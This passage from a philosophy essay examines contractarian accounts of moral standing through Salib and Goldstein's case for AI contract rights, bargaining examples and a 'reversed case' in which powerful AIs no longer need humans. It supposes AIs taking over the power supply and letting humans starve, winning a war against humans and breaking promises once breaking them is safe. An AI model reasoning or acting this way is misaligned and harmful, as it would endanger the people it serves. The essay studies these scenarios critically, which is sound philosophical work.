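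Whether the AI is conscious makes no difference to this argument. A trading program without any experiences could have a bank account and sue its customers, while a pig would get no rights, because it can neither attack humans nor sign a contract. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant costly rights out of kindness. The argument also gives no reason to protect a digital mind that suffers but is too weak to resist its owner. Salib and Goldstein would presumably accept this, since they are asking which rights would keep humans safe. They say that AI welfare may eventually matter for its own sake, and that contract rights would benefit any capable AIs that had welfare, since such AIs could pursue whatever was good for them.

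For the same reason, contract rights need not amount to full moral standing. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because such rights could make the AIs too powerful to bargain with.

### Humans as the weak party

An AI could become so powerful that it needed nothing from humans and risked nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein say their argument fails in that case. Humans would then be like Hume's weak creatures, who can reason but cannot make anyone feel the effects of their resentment.

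They think this could take longer than people expect, because a stronger party can still gain from trading with a weaker one. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI with too few computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, to free its chips for other tasks. But if the AI were short of energy, employing humans would be wasteful, since people need energy too. It would then have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and let humans starve. If human standing depended on mutual advantage, it could therefore depend on whether chips or electricity were scarcer.

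Another of their examples shows how the terms of a bargain could change as AIs become more likely to win a war. Humans and AIs compete for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from a war. The Nash rule divides the 20 saved by avoiding war equally, so each side gets 50. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, they expect 76 and humans expect 4, so the bargain becomes 86 to 14 in the AIs' favour. If the AIs are certain to win, it is 90 to 10.

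Humans get those last 10 units only because conquering them would be destructive. If conquest destroyed nothing, humans would get nothing. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that people might set up a system to destroy valuable resources if AIs took over, which would improve humans' terms. Humans would have the same needs and capacity to reason in all these cases.

A milder version of this could happen among humans. One participant in the discussion of *Moral Alignment* argued that governments gave ordinary people political power largely because their work was too valuable to waste. If AI does most of that work, the powerful may have less reason to share control with everyone else. Habryka had pointed to democracy as a sign that equal shares are realistic, but if this argument is right, democracy is weaker evidence about a world where most people's labour is no longer needed.

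Finding this frightening does not refute Gauthier's theory. He never promised that the ability to bargain would last, and he accepted the same consequence for people who could not contribute. If his aim is to explain when self-interested agents have reason to restrain themselves, he seems to be right about an AI that cares only about its own goals and has nothing to gain from humans, because telling it about human dignity would not give it a reason to restrain itself.

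The reversed case does count against reciprocity as an account of who can be wronged. Suppose Ana says that pigs have no claim on her because they cannot bargain, but also believes that an AI would wrong her if it took her farm once she could no longer resist. She has to give up one of these beliefs. If the AI would wrong her, then standing does not depend on bargaining power, and she needs another reason to deny standing to pigs.

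Ana could say that she can reason and pigs cannot. This argument is closer to Rawls than to Gauthier, and it would protect her no matter how powerful the AI became. But it would not protect Sesha, and the AI might set the minimum for moral personality at a level that no human reaches. Ana would then have to explain why her threshold is less arbitrary than the AI's.

The reversed case has the same structure as Nussbaum's argument about Sesha. People may find it more persuasive because they can imagine being the victims, which is also a reason to be suspicious of how strongly they feel about it. But self-interest cannot explain the whole reaction, since many people who will never be in Sesha's position also think others could wrong her.

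A strict contractarian can answer that Ana should give up the other belief. On this view, the AI would harm her without wronging her, because no agreement between them would still benefit both. The contractarian can add that humans should use their bargaining power while they have it, by refusing to build such an AI or by building one that cares about them. A promise from the AI would not be enough, since the AI would have no selfish reason to keep its word once it could safely break it. Salib and Goldstein also warn that when one side is growing stronger, the other has an incentive to attack before it is too late.

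A more hopeful reply is that powerful AIs may expect still more powerful ones to replace them. They might then support a rule that protects the weak, as the able members of Vanderschraaf's community do. But, as Eriksson objected to Vanderschraaf, self-interest favours a narrower rule, so AIs could protect outdated AIs but not humans.

The contractarian's position is consistent, but it requires giving up the belief that a powerful AI could wrong the humans it no longer needed. Most people are surely more confident of that belief than of any theory that makes standing depend on reciprocity, so the reversed case gives them a good reason to reject the theory. Someone who does not share the belief will see the case only as a reason to be careful about what humans build.
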